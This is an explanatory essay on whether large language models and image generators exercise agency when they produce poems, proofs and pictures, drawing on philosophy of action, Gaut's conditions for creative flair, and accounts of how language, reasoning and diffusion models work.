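# Whether large language models are agents in what they produce

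## What an agent is, and how language models produce text and images

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Such models now generate poems, proofs and computer code, and related systems generate pictures. Philosophers of action and of creativity ask whether these systems are agents when they do so, as a poet or mathematician is, which is a separate question from whether the poems are good.

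The same sonnet could be produced in three different ways. A machine that prints random words could print it by a fluke. A clerk who knows no English could assemble it from a manual that lists words by stress and rhyme and gives rules for combining them. A poet could write it over a week, trying to express something about her father and crossing out weak lines. The *product*, the thing made, is the same in each case, so praise for the rhymes applies equally to every copy. The *producer*, the person or system that made it, differs, and so does the process. The poet had a purpose, understood her subject, judged some lines better than others and checked the work as it grew. Together these amount to *agency in production*. Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, calls the features of a making process that show this agency "flair". Agency doesn't guarantee a good product, since poets who exercise it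 still write plenty of bad sonnets.

### Two senses of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field by its interest in agents, meaning systems that take in information about their surroundings and then act. Wong adds that the textbook never defends the premise that artificial systems are agents. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in their 1995 survey *Intelligent agents*, describe a "weak notion of agency" that an ordinary software process can satisfy if it responds to changes around it, exchanges messages with other agents and takes the initiative in pursuing a goal.

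Agency in this broad sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, score it on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when dust gathers scores low, as does a sponge larva swimming towards the light, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. They add that humans currently set most of AI systems' goals.

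Philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly, for beings that can act intentionally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. Some biological definitions require less but still exclude machines. The entry cites Barandiaran and colleagues, who attribute "minimal agency" to bacteria because they sustain themselves by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings. They do not attribute it to artificial systems, which have no metabolism to maintain.

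Wong separates two easily confused questions: which parts of a system's behaviour are its own actions rather than things that merely happen to it, and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped the second question because they were studying healthy adult humans and assumed that they could act. Nobody can assume this about a language model. To a sceptic, "the model wrote a poem" no more describes an agent's action than "the detergent cleaned the stain" does.

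### Belief, desire and the right kind of cause

The standard theory of intentional action goes back to a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens the collection Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson treats this as one action under several descriptions, intentional under "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". The difference depends on the agent's *primary reason*, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action, so described, is of that kind. Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action.

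An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates why Davidson thinks the reason for an action must be a cause of it. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus the Barber. He also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of his going. If he in fact went for the haircut, something has to make that the real reason, and for Davidson it is that the haircut pair caused him to go and the soda pair did not.

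But as Davidson saw, a movement can be caused by the right belief and desire without being intentional. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. So the theory includes the condition that the right mental states must cause the act *in the right way*, and philosophers have debated for decades what that means. Some require the movement to be sensitive to changing circumstances. A climber acting on purpose would have let go differently if the rope had been sticky. Harry Frankfurt required a mechanism that guides the behaviour as it unfolds. Guidance matters more for writing a sonnet than for flipping a light switch, because a sonnet takes longer and can go wrong at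 every line.

Later versions of the theory add intentions as states separate from beliefs and desires. Someone who wants clean teeth and believes that dentists clean them still won't go to the dentist until they intend to. Applying any version of the theory to a machine also requires a view of what it is to have a belief or a desire. Most defenders of the theory require real internal states with the right content, while Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" requires only that ascribing such states predicts behaviour well.

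### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, the sense that asks for a reason rather than a cause such as a fright. In her example, a man moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps water to fill a house's supply, which is poisoned, in order to kill the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of the same activity, and the series shows how his means fit his ends. If he answers at some point "I did not know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and he was not acting intentionally under that description.

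Anscombe holds that the question "Why did you do that?" still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money is in one's pocket still applies when the answer is "none". Lilian O'Brien disagrees in *Actions and questions*, arguing that "none" states a quantity, whereas "no reason" corrects the false presupposition that there was a reason, much as "I didn't steal the tarts" corrects "Why did you steal the tarts?" People who idly drum their fingers act intentionally, so O'Brien concludes that an action can be intentional even if the question doesn't apply to it. The objection seems sound for finger-drumming, but it matters less for writing a sonnet or proving a theorem, which people rarely do for no reason.

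The question depends on what Anscombe calls practical knowledge, which is the knowledge people ordinarily have of what they are doing without watching themselves do it. She compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the man's basket doesn't match his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. The agent's knowledge is like the shopping list because it sets the standard the action has to meet.

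Philosophers dispute how much of this knowledge an agent needs. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies, unsure whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Davidson required only that the agent know what he is doing under at least one description.

When asked why it used any word in a poem it has just generated, a language model can generate a reason. We can't tell from the reply alone whether that reason guided the choice of word, as a shopper's list guides what he buys, or only describes the choice afterwards, as a detective's list records what the shopper bought.

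### How a language model generates text

The model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of T tokens, as a product of these steps:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to T

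Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The tokens of a user's prompt are among those to the right of the bar.

Suppose the text so far is "The moon is" and, for simplicity, only four tokens can follow. The first column below gives invented probabilities for them. To choose a token, the program lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in that range. "Cold" covers the stretch from 0.50 to 0.80, so a draw of 0.62 selects it. The program appends "cold", and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "The moon is cold". If "tonight" now gets 0.20, the probability of the continuation "cold tonight" is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

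| Next token | As computed | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Two likeliest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 50% | 68% | 38% | 62.5% |
| cold | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37.5% |
| late | 15% | 6% | 21% | 0 |
| cheese | 5% | 1% | 12% | 0 |

The other columns show common adjustments. *Temperature* raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A low temperature favours the most likely token, and a high one makes unlikely tokens such as "cheese" more probable. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt can produce many different poems. The machine that prints random words also relies on chance, but it gives every word the same probability, while a language model's probabilities come from training.

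Training begins with a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the next token is "cold" and the model gave it a probability of 0.30, the penalty is about 1.20, and raising the probability to 0.40 cuts the penalty to about 0.92. Even when the text is a sonnet, this procedure scores only how well the model predicts each token, not how good the poem is.

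A shorter phase of *reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model generates complete answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The scores may come from people's preferences, often through a second model trained to predict them, or from a test of some property such as correctness. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a language model as predicting what is likely to come next according to the statistics of human language. That description fits the first phase exactly, but it needs qualifying after reinforcement learning, because the probabilities also reflect which answers scored well and can drift away from what a human would have written.

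### Reasoning models and LLM agents

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The idea grew out of prompting, where adding "let's think step by step" to a question often improved the answer. Developers then trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, typically on mathematics and programming problems where a program can check the final result. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on that result, and training makes whatever intermediate text tends to precede correct results more probable. Each generated token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a draft, a calculation or a remark that line nine of a poem does not scan can change what follows.

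In an *LLM agent*, a language model runs inside a larger program. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls that program the harness. It assembles the prompt, runs tools, stores results and calls the model again, with no human involved between rounds. Asked for a sonnet, such a system might work as follows. The model generates a draft and a line of code that calls a syllable counter. The harness runs the code and adds to the text the result that line nine has eleven syllables. It then calls the model with the user's request, the latest result and a summary of earlier rounds. The model generates a new line nine and another call to the counter. When the output contains no further code, the harness returns it to the user as the finished poem.

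Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that each round runs the same next-token procedure as before. They also distinguish agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a developer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. This is the computer science sense of "agent", which depends on how a system is built, regardless of whether it has beliefs or intentions.

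### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes in random noise, ranging from a small amount to enough that nothing recognisable remains. In a common version, the noisy value of a pixel is √a × (original value) + √(1 − a) × (noise), where a runs from 1 (clean) down towards 0 (pure static). The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to estimate the noise. With a = 0.64, an original value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the original 0.8.

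The program starts a new picture from pure noise. The network estimates the noise and the program removes part of it, often repeating this for a few dozen steps. Large shapes tend to settle before textures. The prompt steers the process through a text encoder, a network that turns the words into numbers that the image network takes as input at every step. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect by making two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference. A diffusion model reworks the whole picture at every step, while a language model of the kind described above adds one token at a time and leaves the earlier ones in place.

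Developers have combined language models with image generators in several ways. With DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT expand a user's request into a detailed prompt and pass it to a separate image model. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from 2025, encodes the prompt with a language model that can also process images, and a diffusion network then generates the picture. In the image generator OpenAI built into GPT-4o the same year, the model that writes text also generates the image, piece by piece, by predicting what comes next.

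## The four conditions for agency in production

The most detailed list of requirements for agency in production comes from Gaut's 2010 paper *The Philosophy of Creativity*, which holds that creativity requires flair as well as an original and valuable product. Gaut explains flair through four cases in which, in his view, nobody has been creative, however good the result.

### Four cases that Gaut excludes

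Gaut requires the maker to have "at least a relevant purpose", which excludes pure luck, such as accidentally knocking over paints that spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original painting. He still allows some luck, because a painter can notice a promising splash and build a picture around it. Helliwell points out in *Can AI Create with flair?* that Gaut asks here for a purpose and doesn't mention intention. If Gaut requires intention at all, he does so through his separate claim that creative makers must be agents.

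Moody (2025), in *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, quotes the philosopher David Novitz's account of how the inventor Charles Goodyear improved rubber. Goodyear mixed raw rubber with almost anything, including witch hazel, cream cheese and black ink. In 1839 he accidentally dropped a mixture of rubber and sulphur onto a hot surface and discovered vulcanisation, which stops rubber turning brittle in the cold and sticky in the heat. Gaut thinks this was a mechanical search through the available combinations and showed no understanding or skill, so he requires at least some understanding or skill.

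Gaut requires some judgement, for instance about how to apply a rule. This condition excludes only exact rule-following, as when someone fills in a painting-by-numbers kit whose instructions fix every colour and every area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* entry (2023) explains that people must decide whether, when and how to follow a rule of thumb, and Gaut argues that every rule has hard cases where its application is unclear. Helliwell adds that artists often impose strict constraints on themselves and work creatively within them, as the French writers of *littérature potentielle* did.

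Chimpanzees that paint often keep adding to a picture until they have spoiled it. When the result looks good, it is because a trainer took the picture away in time. Gaut concludes that the chimpanzee lacks "an evaluative ability directed to the task at hand". This may not apply to all chimpanzees, since Helliwell cites reports of animals that refuse to continue once a picture is finished. Evaluation also involves more than knowing when to stop. A child who carefully paints a pink cat and then covers it with wet paint could still have judged her work well while she was painting the cat.

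Gaut's four cases make the conditions plausible, but they don't prove that each is necessary. He draws one condition from each case, and most of the cases lack several things at once. The spilled paint also involved no skill, judgement or evaluation, so it can't show that purpose is what matters. Helliwell doubts that Goodyear was conducting a mechanical search. Goodyear tried things haphazardly and succeeded by accident, which makes him more like the person who knocked over the paints. Anyone who worked through every combination in order would need to understand what the options were, or what would count as success. In the painting-by-numbers case, Allen (2025) says in *The Programming Theory of Creativity* that the finished picture isn't creative partly because it isn't new, and that explanation doesn't require a condition on judgement.

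### How much the conditions demand

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity* (2018), restate Gaut's conditions, and their version is stricter in places.

| Excluded case | Gaut (2010) | Paul and Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled paint | A relevant purpose | Proceeding with purpose |
| Goodyear's search | Some degree of understanding or skill | Having and using genuine understanding of the domain |
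| Painting by numbers | Some judgement in how to apply a rule, if there is one | Judgement sensitive to the domain, for example about whether a rule is appropriate |
| The chimpanzee | An ability to evaluate the task at hand | Evaluating the process while going through it, and knowing when to continue, change or stop |

The largest difference concerns understanding. Gaut sometimes writes "understanding or skill" and sometimes only "understanding". In a 2009 paper he describes skills as accomplishments that people have to learn, can practise and don't all share. Making music is a skill, but breathing isn't, because nobody learns it. Helliwell argues that some trained image generators have skill by these standards, and that skill doesn't require understanding, since a great actor may be unable to explain what she does and great athletes don't always make great coaches.

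The examples are weaker than they look, because an actor who can't explain her technique may still understand her character very well. Some philosophers also hold that knowledge of facts always guides skill. Gaut's stated reason for doubting that computers can be creative is John Searle's argument that programs cannot understand anything. If skill is enough for flair, that argument does not show that computers lack flair.

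The two versions also differ over evaluation. A poet who writes fifty sonnets without pausing and picks out the best one the next day has the ability to evaluate sonnets, which is all Gaut's wording requires. Paul and Stokes require her to use that ability during the process, so she passes their test only if choosing among finished sonnets is part of making one.

Gaut speaks of "some degree" of understanding, and judgement also comes in degrees. This fits how people talk about creativity. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, says that an average pop song may be somewhat creative without being as creative as John Coltrane's *Giant Steps*. But if a producer needs some amount of all four conditions, a large amount of one can't make up for having none of another. Gaut doesn't say how much of each is enough, so two people could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether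 it has flair.

The conditions apply to a process, so a producer can meet them once and never again. Brainard imagines Ted, a teenager who spends his free time watching TikTok videos. One day he thinks of an original joke, makes props, films and edits a good video, and then goes back to watching. Ted did one creative thing without being a creative person. Similarly, one bad poem wouldn't show that a language model never exercises agency in production, and one good performance wouldn't show that it usually does.

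Paul and Stokes leave open a simpler alternative to the four conditions, under which a product need only be the non-accidental result of someone's agency. They suggest that flair may just be a fuller account of the same thing, but the two seem to differ in the case of painting by numbers. The woman with the kit intends every brushstroke, and the picture is no accident, so she passes the simpler test but fails Gaut's. She is certainly an agent, but someone else has already decided how the picture will look, so she exercises very little agency over its appearance.

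The conditions become much easier to meet if we read them only as ruling out bad cases. Helliwell quotes Gaut, who wrote in 2009 that flair should "at least rule out" accidents and mechanical searches. A diffusion model starts from random noise, but its training shapes the result, so its pictures are not pure luck. It also doesn't work through a list of possible pictures. On this reading, it already differs from both the spilled paint and a mechanical search, even though no one has shown that it has a purpose or understands anything.

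It seems too generous to define flair only by the bad cases it excludes. Gaut doesn't count a tree that produces an elegant canopy as creative, because a tree has no beliefs or desires. Yet the tree's growth isn't pure luck, a search through combinations or obedience to somebody's instructions, and nobody has to stop it at the right moment, so under this definition the tree would arguably have flair. The conditions pick out agency only if they require purpose, understanding, judgement and evaluation to be present.

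### Whether it matters how a thing was made

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is new and valuable, however it came about. Paul and Stokes argue that it must also come from the right kind of process, one that involves its maker's agency. They give several arguments and concede that none is conclusive by itself.

Paul and Stokes begin with how people justify calling something creative. In their example, Maggie says that Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* is creative, and Phil asks her why. She might mention that it looks like nothing before it, but they think she is more likely to describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he wanted to express. They conclude that her judgement was partly about his process all along.

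Moody objects that people constantly call things creative without knowing how they were made. If Paul and Stokes were right and Maggie had never heard of Pollock, she would have to give up her claim as soon as Phil questioned it. Moody finds their argument more convincing as a defence of "Pollock is creative", which is a claim about the producer.

Paul and Stokes can reply that people assume things about a process without knowing much about it. Brainard describes a canvas covered in splashes and swirls of paint. You might call it creative if you learned that Pollock had painted it, but probably not if you learned that it was a muralist's drop cloth. A viewer who changes her mind on hearing about the muralist must have been assuming that an artist made it. This answers part of Moody's objection, but it doesn't settle whether the viewer should stop calling the canvas creative or only stop crediting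 someone with creativity.

The next argument is about how people use the word "creative". "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, although sunsets are beautiful and have causes. Paul and Stokes say the missing element is agency. They also think that someone who said "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" would have misunderstood the word.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reply that people increasingly use the word "creative" for things without intentions. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's digitised books and in a large collection of online news, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" became more common in both, with a sharp rise in books from about 2017. They admit that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. A bigger problem is that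 people were writing more about AI in general, so almost any phrase containing "AI" would have become more common. "Creative AI" can also be the name of a type of software, as "creative writing" is the name of a type of writing.

Some theorists knowingly describe things without agency as creative, which is better evidence against Paul and Stokes. Rudolf Arnheim, for example, called the arrangement of a tree's branches creative. Pearson and colleagues argue that a theory should explain such uses of the word if it can, instead of dismissing them all as mistakes.

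Paul and Stokes also argue that to call someone creative is to praise them, and that we don't praise people for what they aren't responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snowboarder whose tracks, unknown to her, form a pleasing pattern when seen from above. She earns no praise for the pattern because she didn't mean to make it. But we can admire the pattern without praising her, so the argument works only if calling a thing creative also praises a person. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Derek Turner deny that creativity has to earn this kind of praise, and they count evolution as creative.

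Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants make their equivalents of paintings and tools by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe. They judge that this world would contain no creativity. The example makes their view clear, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks evolution is creative.

These arguments are all about what the word "creative" means. If they fail, a poem could be creative even though nobody exercised agency in writing it. But a poet who works on a sonnet for a week would still differ from a clerk who assembles the same sonnet from a manual. The four conditions describe that difference, so they remain useful for asking about agency in production even if Gaut is wrong about creativity.

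### Intending what one has not yet conceived

The condition of purpose raises what the philosopher Antonia Peacocke calls the problem of creative intention. Most philosophers agree that a creative product must be new to its maker, though it needn't be new to the world. If a poet already intended to write a particular line, the line was not new to her when she wrote it. If she didn't intend it, it is hard to see why it belongs to her any more than the spilled paint belongs to the person who knocked it over. Allen divides the problem into two questions, how anything can be both intended and new, and why makers deserve credit for features they didn't foresee.

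In Peacocke's solution, as Allen describes it, an artist begins with a "proto-work" that she can at first think of only as "this" or "that". The proto-work places requirements on her, and she forms intentions such as to do justice to *that*. She then refines the actual work until it matches the proto-work. Because she never specifies the whole work in advance, it can still surprise her.

Allen objects that some creative work doesn't begin with even a vague idea of the result. For example, a naturalist sets out to catalogue the beetles in her backyard, finds one with strange markings, and investigates whether it is a new species. She had no proto-work in mind when she began, only curiosity about beetles.

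Allen proposes instead that creative people have intentions at two levels. Broad "planning intentions" make certain specific "implementation intentions" more likely without determining them. In one example, Chris, a novelist, plans a science-fiction novel about climate change and space colonies. While working on it, he reads articles about depopulation and suddenly thinks of a twist: the voyage to the colony is really a scheme to get rid of people, and the ship has no destination. Chris didn't plan the twist, but it came from carrying out his plan to write the novel. The person who spilled the paint wasn't carrying out any intention by tripping, so she gets no credit under this theory.

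But making an intention more likely can't be enough. Suppose planning the novel makes Chris so anxious that he decides to type nonsense to calm down, and the nonsense happens to be a good chapter. His plan made that decision more likely, and the decision produced the chapter, but he doesn't deserve credit for its quality. Davidson's climber, whose desire caused his hands to slip, raises the same difficulty. Allen's theory also needs the plan to lead to the product in the right way.

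Sudden insights are harder still. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly realised that benzene has a ring structure while staring at a fire and imagining a snake biting its tail. One reply is that Kekulé had been working on the problem for a long time, and that a process can continue through breaks while the mind works unconsciously. This is better than denying that the idea was a creative product, which Allen considers but finds counterintuitive.

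Credit might also rest on what a work expresses about its author. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* discusses Frances, a character in a Sally Rooney novel, who decides that people who praise her poem are praising something beautiful in how she thinks and feels. If she is right, a poet can deserve credit for a line she never planned because it expresses her way of seeing things.

Gaut's own condition is mild enough to avoid the hardest part of the puzzle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that anyone acting creatively must start out partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. A poet who sets out to express something about her father therefore has a relevant purpose, even if she doesn't yet know any of the lines.

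### Fleming, Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a fungus came in through an open window and contaminated one of his bacterial cultures. He saw that the bacteria around the fungus had died, leaving clear patches, and he identified the fungus as a kind of *Penicillium*. Moody quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who says that someone else would have thrown the dish away as dirty. Fleming knew enough about bacteria to see that the clear patches mattered.

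Fleming wasn't looking for penicillin, so he meets the condition of purpose only if studying bacteria is purpose enough. Goodyear meets it more clearly, because he was looking for an improved rubber and found one. He also recognised his success, which is a kind of evaluation. The two differ mainly in understanding. Moody says that Goodyear learned nothing about the chemistry of rubber that would have let him extend his result, and had to rely on luck. Fleming also used judgement, since he wasn't following a rule when he took an interest in a spoiled culture. So an accident can be part of a process with flair, depending on what the person does with it.

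IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In a 2003 passage that Helliwell quotes, Gaut called it "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess". It examined vastly more positions than any human could and picked the move most likely to win. Kasparov also thinks ahead, so thinking ahead doesn't in itself make play uncreative. Gaut's point is that Kasparov can't play well just by examining huge numbers of positions, and has to do something else.

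Deep Blue's moves were not accidents, and they served the aim of winning, though its engineers gave it that aim. It also evaluated constantly, since it had to compare positions to choose a move. It therefore comes close to meeting two of the conditions as Gaut words them, and fails mainly on understanding and judgement.

A product can reveal little about whether its producer met these conditions, as an early geometry program that Moody discusses shows. The program worked methodically back from a statement towards the axioms and proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The ancient mathematician Pappus had given the same proof, having thought of lifting the triangle out of the page and turning it over. He could see what was unusual about the proof and could have used the idea elsewhere, whereas the program had no way to identify it as more interesting than any other.

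AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, is a harder case. It plays Go, a board game with too many possible games for any computer to examine them all. One neural network, the policy network, suggests promising moves, and another, the value network, evaluates the resulting positions. A search procedure uses both to simulate how the game might continue and selects the move most likely to lead to a win.

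AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in 2016, broke with the conventions of good play, and hardly any human would have chosen it. It turned out to be brilliant. Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move convinced him it was creative. But AlphaGo found the move roughly by calculating probabilities, and we can't infer from how surprising the move was whether the process that produced it had flair.

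Helliwell thinks it unclear whether Gaut should exclude AlphaGo. The program searches, but its networks learned through training to narrow the search to a small part of the possibilities, so it has a good claim to skill. It also has a better claim to judgement than Deep Blue, because no programmer wrote a rule for playing move 37. It is much less clear whether it has the "genuine understanding" of Go that Paul and Stokes would require.

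Moody credits AlphaGo with limited agency, because it works towards a fixed goal in a sharply defined domain. It never has to decide what is worth attempting. Every game ends in a win or a loss, which gives the value network a definite outcome to predict. Nothing similar settles whether a line in a sonnet is good enough to keep, so a producer of poems would need a kind of judgement that AlphaGo doesn't need.

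## Purpose: whether the output serves an aim, and whose aim it is

Suppose a woman asks a language model for a sonnet for her mother's seventieth birthday, and the model generates one. Someone who says the sonnet has a purpose might mean only that it is no accident, because training made such text likely after such a request. They might mean that it serves the woman's aim of pleasing her mother. They might mean that something inside the system represented a goal, such as ending on "years", and steered the earlier words towards it. Or they might mean that the system set itself the aim of writing the sonnet, as a poet might decide, unasked, to write about her father.

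Producing something non-accidentally, serving an aim, representing a goal and choosing that goal are different things. The shape of a tree's canopy is no accident, but it needn't serve anyone's aims. A fountain pen serves its owner's aims without representing any goal. A chess program represents checkmate and searches for moves that lead to it, but its programmers chose that aim. Gaut requires "a relevant purpose", but his example of spilled paint rules out only accidents, so it doesn't settle how much more a producer needs.

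A pen has a *derived purpose*, one it has only because someone else built it or uses it for that purpose. A common argument against counting language models as agents is that all their purposes are derived too.

### The argument from derived purpose

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives the example of a program that monitors a user's mental health. The program learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it in advance. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk and suggests a helpline. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone can't explain this caution, because it comes from the designers' aim of getting people to seek help.

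Users' prompts are another source of borrowed aims. Applied to the birthday sonnet, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every goal that a current AI system pursues comes from the people who designed, trained or prompted it, or is a sub-goal that serves one of their goals.
2. A goal that a system pursues only because of other people's aims belongs to those people.
3. An agent in the full sense pursues goals of its own.
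4. So current AI systems are not agents in the full sense, and the purpose of the sonnet belongs to the woman who asked for it.

Popa grants that AI systems can work unsupervised, learn from their surroundings and set sub-goals, and she is willing to credit the more flexible ones with "minimal" agency. But their sub-goals serve goals that people chose, whereas an animal's goals of surviving and reproducing don't serve anyone's project. Even if scientists created artificial organisms that reproduced, Popa argues, their reproduction would serve a research project, perhaps because it cost less than building each generation from scratch.

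Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions also ends with the woman's request. The fourth line mentions seventy years because the poem is for a seventieth birthday, and the poem is for a birthday because she asked for that. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, observe that creative programs generally can't explain why they are being creative without appealing to their designers' goals and values. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people supply its objectives and decide how to use it.

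### Where people's own aims come from

An aim can come from someone else and still become the producer's own. If a patron commissions a painter to paint his daughter in a blue dress, the patron chose the dress, but the painter still paints the portrait on purpose.

A defender of the argument can reply that the painter took the job for her own reasons. She needed the money or liked the girl's face, and she could have refused. Language models refuse some requests too, but training produced both their refusals and their compliance. On this version of the argument, someone else's aim becomes your own only by serving aims you already have.

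But the painter's other aims also came from outside her. She wants food because her species evolved to feel hunger, and she loves painting because her father taught her. She didn't choose to have either aim. If an aim with an outside origin couldn't be a person's own, nobody would have any aims of their own.

Popa answers the case of hunger by saying that evolution only looks like design. Nobody intended animals to survive, whereas people do intend AI systems to do certain things. This answer doesn't cover upbringing. Parents may decide before their daughter is born that she will be a violinist, and start her lessons at four. If she loves the violin at thirty and practises every day, the aim of playing well is hers, even though her parents intended her to have it.

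Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), argues that a theory of agency should be neutral about origins, allowing that an agent could come from evolution, deliberate design or something else. One practical reason he gives is that a theory that excluded machines from the start couldn't describe how they differ from one another. This shows that neutrality is useful but doesn't prove that origins are irrelevant. The violinist example gives separate support for neutrality.

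The aim is the violinist's own because she can weigh it against having children, switch from concertos to folk music, or give it up. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) have a similar idea in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, where they define agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They require an agent's behaviour to be "authentic", meaning that it depends on what that individual has experienced and learned over time. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but thought that combining existing LLM-agent designs might produce one.

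The argument from derived purpose fails if it relies only on where a model's aims came from. It would succeed if models could only carry out the aims they receive, and could never weigh them against others, revise them or drop them.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system counts as having goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, regardless of what is inside it or where the goals came from. A person playing against a chess program does better by assuming it wants to capture her queen than by trying to trace its calculations.

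Dung uses this idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness. A system has it if it reaches certain states in many different situations and returns to them after disturbances. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to get sums right doesn't help us predict what it will do. A chess program does qualify, and so does a large language model, because Dung thinks we can best predict its behaviour by assuming that its goal is to predict text accurately.

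Predicting text accurately is a different goal from writing a good sonnet. If a prompt begins with eight clumsy lines, the most accurate prediction may be six more clumsy lines. After reinforcement learning on people's preferences, we can often predict a model's behavior better by assuming that it is trying to satisfy the user. On that assumption, it will probably make the sonnet rhyme, and offer a new line nine if the user complains about the old one.

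*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes that an AI system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Language models work in a wide range of settings, but Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do. If a change in the prompt's layout made a model write a worse birthday sonnet, it would be harder to describe the model as trying to please the user.

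People also see goals too easily. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which viewers watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Dennett's test is stricter because the description must predict what happens next. Even when a system passes, the test doesn't show whether a represented goal or something else produced the behaviour.

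Dung accepts that minimal goal-directedness is only part of agency. He scores systems on five dimensions, and a chatbot without tools does poorly on most of them:

| Dimension | What it measures | A chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking out some states over others | Present at least minimally |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without outside intervention, and learning about the world | Fails the minimum, because it waits for a prompt |
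| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Fails the minimum, because it only outputs text |
| Planning | Making linked decisions over a long period | Very limited if it can't carry knowledge between conversations |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | Not established; Dung's examples are humans and perhaps intelligent animals |

An LLM agent would score higher on efficacy, because its harness runs code, and on autonomy, because the harness keeps calling the model between user prompts. Someone still has to start it, but a painter who works only on commission also waits for someone to ask, and her portraits are no less purposeful for that. Waiting for a prompt seems to matter less for agency in production than for agency in general.

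### Learning for the sake of later results

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only the right kind of training can give a system goals. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of how learning turns behaviour into action. A bird tries some red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck when it sees one. The inner state it has when it sees a pellet now causes pecking because that state goes along with red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, learned to connect inner states with outputs in the same way, yet doesn't seem to pursue anything.

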